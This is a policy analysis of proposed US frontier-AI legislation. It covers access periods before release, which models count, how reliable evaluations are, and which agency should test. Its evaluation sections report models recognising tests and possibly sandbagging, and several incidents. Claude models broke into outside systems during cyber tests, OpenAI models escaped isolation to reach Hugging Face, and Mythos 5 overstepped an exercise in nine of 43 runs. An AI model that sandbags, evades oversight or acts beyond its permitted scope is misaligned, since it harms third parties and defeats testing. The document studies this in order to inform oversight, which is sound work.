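Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, and independent verification organisations would assess the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

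The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors are two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, but have not yet introduced a bill. (Warner has a separate bill with the same short name, which concerns AI-generated sexual abuse images, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).)

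The evaluators would test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

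Evaluators who already work at a company depend much less on an access period. They could test both an early checkpoint and the final model, and ask an engineer why a score had changed. But after months among the developer's staff, they may come to share the staff's assumptions, so the government would probably need to rotate them or have someone else check their work.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic went from first using Mythos Preview internally to the much more capable Mythos 5.1 in about seven months. By the time the provisions took effect, evaluators might be testing models much stronger than those Congress had in mind.

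Representative Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version would no longer override stronger state laws, and it would let the government block dangerous models without setting binding safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### Emergency powers

An access period applies to every covered model, whereas officials can use an emergency power only when they think a particular model is dangerous. They can, however, use that power long after release.

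The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official, including the president, could otherwise restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

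Such a rule might have changed what happened to Fable 5 in June. The flaws that Amazon's researchers found would probably not have met the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk. But Commerce based its letter partly on the risk of foreign military use, so it could have argued it was acting for a different reason.

Other proposals would give emergency powers to different officials or on different terms. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, long before most of the law took effect. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were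 also working on a power to block unsafe models, combined with limits on state laws.

These powers are much less useful if officials don't know that a model is dangerous. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER text covers every frontier developer, but only the very largest would need an outside assessor with a duty to alert the secretary. Officials would learn about dangerous models from other developers only through incident reports or by chance. A duty to give access would help fill this gap, even if the agency that tests the model has no power to stop it.

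### What the companies have proposed

In June, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block the deployment of models that fail. It then turned the proposal into a confidential draft bill and showed it to members of Congress, and Politico obtained the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a deployment only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

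Evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically test developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to ask a judge to block the release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

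Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stopping a release would certainly take longer, because Commerce would have to persuade a judge first, whereas it took Fable 5 off the market in an evening with a letter. People who thought that letter was an overreaction may see the delay as an advantage. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

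In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the draft. He called for evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act draft does, and for a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would end when the company started using the model for its own research, rather than at release, as Warner's 21 days would.

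OpenAI's June proposal is closer to Warner's first bill. The proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. Developers would publish the findings and say how they had responded, which Warner's bill does not require. The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If CAISI then missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

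By September OpenAI wanted somewhat more. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked for mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", meaning tests of whether a model behaves as intended. "Gates" suggests that a model that fails cannot be released, but how strict such a rule would be depends heavily on whether the company or the government decides what counts as failing.

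| Proposal | Who tests | Could the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | No | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in July |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, release needs approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for dangerous models | New text, without its former Republican co-lead |
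| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Yes, through a court | Anthropic has promised changes |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI | No | Company proposal |

### How many days are enough

The little published evidence on how long government testers need suggests that a prepared agency can measure familiar capabilities quickly. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, although more time might have changed their results. CAISI completed its extra tests of GPT-5.6 in the 13 days between the model's limited preview and its public release, but OpenAI had been showing officials the model's abilities before then.

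Trials with human participants take longer. Anthropic's biology trial gave each participant three days, but the company also had to recruit 28 biologists and have their protocols graded. Twenty-one days therefore looks long enough for an agency to run its existing tests, but too short to design and run a new human trial.

Repairs take even longer. Six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, almost none of the software flaws it had found were patched, and a 45-day period is only three days longer. Defenders would gain more from early access to the model or its findings than from a few more weeks of government testing.

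More time also doesn't guarantee that testers will find the problem that matters. Government testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found the technique that worried Commerce.

The date the law counts back from can matter more than the number of days. Mythos Preview went to partners on April 7, and Fable 5 reached the public on June 9. The table shows when officials would have received Mythos Preview if Anthropic had released it to the public on June 9.

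| Access period | Counted back from partner release, April 7 | Counted back from public release, June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | March 17 | May 19 |
| 30 days | March 8 | May 10 |
| 45 days | February 21 | April 25 |

Lengthening the period from 21 to 45 days would have given officials the model 24 days earlier. Counting back from the partner release instead of the public release would have given it to them 63 days earlier. A 45-day period before public release would still have started 18 days after the partners got the model, while the same period before partner release would have started three days before Anthropic's own staff began using it.

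Warner's first bill leaves this point unclear. Giving a model to partners might count as introducing it into commerce, but the section's heading refers to "public release". Congress should settle this by counting from the first release to anyone outside the company other than testers.

Longer reviews also require more staff and computing power. Suppose seven developers each release a covered model every three months, making 28 models a year. With 21-day reviews, an agency would be testing between one and two models at any time, on average. With 45-day reviews, it would be testing between three and four. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's plan on related grounds, arguing that the requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every release, because developers may release a model when CAISI runs late.

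Minor updates would add to the queue. OpenAI's blueprint asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but Warner's bill has none. A full access period for each small update would be wasteful, but exempting all updates would miss large jumps like the one between checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

On this evidence, access starting 30 days before the first outside release seems a reasonable compromise, provided the developer hands over its own test results on the first day. A shorter period could work for updates that barely change a model's abilities. For a major model, even 21 days would be much better than no guaranteed access.

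### Four ways to decide which models count

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The July FRONTIER text sets its basic threshold at 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. A 2025 bill to have the Energy Department test advanced systems also defines them by training compute, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

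A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve.

*Revenue and spending.* The July FRONTIER text gives heavier duties to bigger companies. The thresholds are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending for a "large" developer, and $5 billion and $10 billion for a "very large" one. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June draft would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The July text dropped this exemption for its basic duties, so they would also apply to a well-funded company with no revenue.

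The sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, that tying coverage to large research budgets leaves smaller innovators free to build. This is a good reason to spare small companies an annual audit, but a weaker reason to exempt them from giving the government access to a dangerous model, since an attacker could misuse the model regardless of its developer's revenue.

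*Measured capability.* Warner's first bill covers a model, or a system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to measure this. The definition addresses the danger directly, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the bill covers it. The board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting, but the bill does not delay the access duty, so developers might at first have to guess whether their models counted.

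*A classified threshold.* The classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 is also based on capability. It can work in a voluntary scheme, where a developer can ask whether its model is covered, but fining a company for exceeding a threshold it was not allowed to see would be hard to justify.

### Five difficult models

The table applies each test to five models with serious cyber capabilities. It shows whether the test would cover the model or its developer, but coverage does not always mean that an agency would get access.

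| Model | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue and spending tiers | Capability, as in Warner's first bill | Classified cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a small, efficient developer | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer volunteers |
| System of several smaller models | Probably not | Depends on the company | Yes | Unclear |
| Modified open-weight model | Original developer perhaps; modifier probably not | Modifier probably not | Yes | Reportedly excluded |
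| Chinese model | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Yes | Excluded if open-weight |
| Never released | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Yes, but no access without a release | Developer may ask |

Suppose a company with 30 employees trains a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the FRONTIER threshold. If the model is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Warner's definition would cover it even though a compute test would not. The company might not know its model is covered, because it may be unable to afford a serious cyber test. CAISI could offer small developers a free screening test, with a full access period only for models that do well on it.

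Combining models is another way a system could escape a compute test. One model might search for flaws, a second write exploits and a third check the results, with each below 10^26 operations. Warner's bill explicitly covers such systems, but its access section does not define the "provider" that must notify the NSA. If a customer combines models that their developers sold separately, the provider could be the customer, the developers or the company that hosts the system.

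The words "could be modified" matter most for models with open weights. A developer might publish a model trained to refuse cyberattacks, and someone else might remove the refusals in an afternoon. Warner's definition would require access before publication, while the developer can still change the plan. It would also stop a developer from avoiding the law by putting strong filters on a dangerous model. But the bill doesn't limit how much modification counts. Almost any good coding model could become highly capable at hacking with enough further training, so the board would need to specify a realistic budget for whoever modifies the model.

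The main problem with Chinese models is enforcement. Warner's bill applies to foreign commerce and has no exception for foreign companies, but a Chinese developer is very unlikely to send its weights to the NSA three weeks before release. If it has no American offices or customers, the attorney general may have nobody to fine. The law would be easier to enforce against US cloud companies that host the model, if it treated them as providers. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation. This would give foreign developers who want government customers a reason to cooperate, but it would not affect a criminal who downloads the weights.

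As written, Warner's definition covers all five models, but a developer may not know that it applies until somebody has tested the model. A sensible law could use compute to decide which developers must always test their models, and capability to decide which models any developer must hand over. Developers would then usually know before training whether they had to test, and a small company with an unusually dangerous model would still have to hand it over.

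### Models that never leave the company

A model can be dangerous even if its developer only uses it internally. Thieves can steal its weights, staff can misuse it, and it can attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It can also help build its successor.

If the duty to give access began only with release, officials would not get access to a model used only internally, even with a perfect coverage threshold. Under Warner's first bill, a developer could probably use a model internally for years without giving it to the NSA, because it would never have introduced the model into commerce. The MONITOR Act also ties its duty to release, which requires prior approval. This gap in access will grow as companies use their strongest models for more of their own research, because they may have less reason to release them quickly.

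The SAFE AI Act draft addresses internal use most directly, since government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI's blueprint proposes lighter oversight through periodic outside assessments that would prioritize highly capable internal deployments. These assessments could detect a slow build-up of capability, but a developer might start using a powerful model soon after one ended.

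Congress could require a developer to give the agency access to a model before its planned release or when the developer makes it widely available to staff, whichever comes first. For Mythos Preview, this would have meant access six weeks before the partner announcement. The rule would not delay staff, because the agency could test the model while they used it. Amodei's suggested wait would give officials more protection, but the company would lose two or three months of research with its best model. A developer could try to avoid either rule by keeping a model within a small team, so the law would also need to cover models that do important research for only a few people.

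## How far officials can rely on a test result

Warner's first bill would give the NSA three weeks to test a new model, but the agency's testers could still reach the wrong conclusion. A model may fail a test it would have passed with better tools or more attempts, or pass a test and still be unable to break into a well-defended network. How well officials can correct for these errors depends on what they can see besides the score.

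### Why a low score can hide a capability

Testers can miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, on average. Testers who run it ten times have a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), while an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit in UK AISI's tests, 300 attempts at one exercise could use 30 billion tokens.

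Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the first in three of ten, but the difference could be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later checkpoint's success on a second test range is better evidence that it improved.

More attempts won't make up for poor elicitation or a small computing budget. Some models become more capable when they run for longer, as Barnett notes, so a developer that tests with little computing power may report that a model is less capable than it would be for an attacker with more.

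Someone may also build better tools for a model after the test. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from systems that combine models with tools and environments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, can increase the threat even if the model itself doesn't change. Testers can't try tools that don't exist yet, so an agency would need to keep its access after release and repeat the important tests.

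A harder problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the tests from the real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well over a year old, and newer models are probably better at this.

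A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only when it expects someone to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

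A model's awareness that it is being tested makes tests of behaviour less reliable, but it affects tests of skill less. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognises the exercise as a test. If it fails, it may lack the skill or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They can also train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was withholding. Ordinary customers usually can't do either with a closed model.

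### Why a high score can overstate the danger

The Last Ones has no active defenders, so completing it does not show that a model could rob a large bank. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to check success. A real intruder may have to work out which machine matters, stay unnoticed for weeks and recover when a defender changes the passwords.

Even so, several accidents in 2026 showed that the skill can carry over to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cyber tests in which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In another test, according to IT Brief New Zealand, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously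 unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. These break-ins are stronger evidence of danger than any score on a cyber range, though they don't show how the models would do against a well-defended bank.

A model can answer biology questions very well and still be of little help in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), one of the best recent uplift trials, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

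The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect but not a doubling.

This result isn't reassuring about current models, because the trial ran in the summer of 2025 and UK AISI has since concluded that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei gave no numbers in the reply, and an official who had only that remark couldn't tell how many people took part, which model they used or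 whether the trials involved laboratory work.

### What each level of access adds, and what it risks

An agency that doubts a score can ask for more access, but each kind of access creates its own security problem.

| Access | What testers can learn | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer could get, and how well the safeguards work | The company can see the agency's questions |
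| A version without safeguards | What someone could do after getting past the filters | Harmful answers, and damage to outsiders if the test escapes |
| Internal records and staff | What the developer overlooked or left out, and how its monitoring works in practice | Leaks of trade secrets and of weaknesses in the company's security |
| Model weights | What further training brings out, and how the model works internally | A thief who copies them has the model permanently |

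Even ordinary queries, the safest option, carry some risk. If the NSA asked a model about a particular weakness in a power station's control system, the company could learn what worried the agency, and so could anyone who had broken into the company's servers.

Testing without safeguards can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default. This is a sensible change, but it gives the model fewer tools, so the safer test may understate what the model can do.

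Internal records can reveal problems that the developer has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for possible break-ins and announced three on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its July account was incomplete, apparently by mistake, and an outsider with only that account could not have known that anything was missing.

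Records also help with questions that no test of the model can settle. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. Those procedures can fail for a long time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

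A model's weights are the riskiest thing to share, because each testing agency that kept a copy would give foreign spies another target. Testers can get most of the benefit by working on the developer's servers, provided the developer lets them retrain the model and inspect its workings. They would need their own copy mainly for classified tests that the developer must not see.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

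METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) is a useful test of how much an outsider can learn from a company document. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The section under review argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

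Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

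Experts could therefore agree with the company's conclusion after reading a long and fairly candid document, but they could not confirm it. Officials with only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. The review concerns misalignment, which is harder to test than hacking, so officials might be able to rely more on a report about hacking capability.

Anthropic's February report used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. In an earlier review of that section, METR (2026) found a simpler kind of error: Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Someone who read only the summary could not have found the missing answer.

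Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed also differed. In the public version of the August report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public statement gave readers too much confidence that the speed-up was less than double, though it wasn't false.

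METR had the private report and extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This difference is important for officials because such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare.

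### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got its data on research speed by working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

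METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. However, the assessment states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and how much they mattered, so readers at least know that they can't check the conclusion themselves.

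Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

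Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of their access are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It may publish reports and explain the limits of its access.

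Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in more detail:

- *Access.* Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. It can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many old transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
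- *Independence.* OpenAI approves the individual assessors and pays for computing, but it doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.
- *Publication.* Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.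 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they break Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems fair for now, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027.

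These arrangements help the public more reliably than they help the government. The published terms give no federal agency a right to the evaluators' findings, and the agreements are private, so officials may have to wait for the redacted public version. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models withholds some of the information officials would most want. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, could report their findings directly to their own department.

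### Which access a report cannot replace

If a developer hands over its full test logs, including the model version, prompts, tools and number of attempts, officials can spot a weak test without rerunning it. With these logs, they rarely need to query the model as an ordinary customer would before release, because that kind of access mainly shows how well the filters work.

A developer's report cannot replace an agency's own tests on a version of the model without safeguards. The developer can describe only the prompts and tools it tried, while an agency may know of attack methods the developer has never seen. For cyber and biological capabilities, Congress should secure access to this version before any other kind of access, with tests run in strict isolation and, where possible, on the developer's own servers.

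A report also can't replace raw records and conversations with staff, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An agency could get some of this benefit without six people in every office. If it had the right to pick a sample of transcripts and to choose which of the test engineers to question, it would catch some of the same errors at a much lower risk to trade secrets.

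## Which agency receives the information and what it may do with it

A government agency has to read the test logs, question the engineers and decide whom to warn. The main candidates are CAISI (the Commerce Department's small testing centre) and the NSA, which has far more people and does most of its work in secret. Developers will want to know who else can see a report and whether anyone can use it against them.

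### CAISI's staff, money and troubles

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Of this, $10 million is a regular appropriation and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. If CAISI spent its whole budget on testing 28 models a year, it would have about $540,000 for each one. One House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House rule allows. A broader draft would have authorised $100 million.

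CAISI is small but has a reputation for having some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That title is CAISI's new name, though the older one remains in common use. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

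CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20 after three months, but gave no reason. Quartz (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI in the meantime.

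The administration also limited what CAISI could publish. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has still published assessments of two Chinese models since then, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but these do not cover what it found in unreleased American models. The Chinese assessments may also have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship.

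Even good tests may have little effect if no one is required to consider the results. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls took them offline, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's results influenced the decision.

### What the NSA adds

The NSA has skills that CAISI cannot match. Its testers can compare a model with classified attack methods, and they know what foreign hackers can already do, which is the right baseline for measuring uplift. It also has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test top models and handle an encryption crisis. That claim seems too dismissive of CAISI, which has tested frontier models for two years, but it is probably right about encryption.

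In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name any companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean security testing or using finished models for the agency's daily work. A presidential memorandum from June told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, so the NSA is a customer of the companies whose models it examines.

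| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber expertise | Strong but small team | Very large, including code-breaking |
| Biology and chemistry | Part of its public mandate | No role under the June order |
| Money and staff | About $15 million; under a third of UK AISI's staff | Tens of thousands of people at headquarters; secret budget |
| Classified work | Can take part, but leads only unclassified tests | Runs its own |
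| Openness | Publishes some assessments, with limits since June | Keeps its benchmark and results classified |
| Independence | Exposed to White House politics; sits in a department that promotes business | Part of the Defense Department; uses the models itself |

Neither agency is clearly independent. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more generally that agency cuts and the influence of outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's oversight. The NSA is harder for a White House aide to pressure, but its parent department is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

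Each report should go to both CAISI and the NSA, with CAISI leading on biology and the NSA on classified cyber tests. The NSA has no public role in judging biological findings, and without the NSA, CAISI's staff might not recognise that a new exploit matched something a foreign government was preparing. CISA should also get the cyber findings so that it can warn hospitals and utilities. In April the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

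### Early access for an agency that exploits flaws

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps protect American ones. Both jobs depend on finding software flaws, and they conflict when a foreign ministry and an American hospital run the same software. If the NSA tells the software's maker about a flaw, the resulting patch protects both the hospital and the ministry.

With early access to models, the NSA would face this choice much more often. Suppose a developer gives the agency a model 30 days before trusted partners get it, and testers use it to find 200 unknown flaws in popular router software. The NSA could report the flaws or use them for spying. Once the partners have the model, they will probably find and repair many of the same flaws, so the agency would have a reason unrelated to public safety to delay the release.

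The NSA is already using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and is evaluating how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One.

The reported request to pause encryption research may have been defensive, since intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it might want to keep others from learning how. The NSA disputes the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Its public behaviour also counts against the second motive, because an agency that mainly wanted to exploit weaknesses in encryption would not have urged the owners of sensitive networks to switch to newer encryption, as the NSA did sooner than the companies expected.

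The NSA could continue its offensive work without a role in testing, since it could still buy models or use them after release. Most Americans would presumably want it to keep up with its foreign rivals. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). Keeping flaws secret may become less useful as more models can find them. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks, so by May others might have found a flaw that the NSA kept secret in April.

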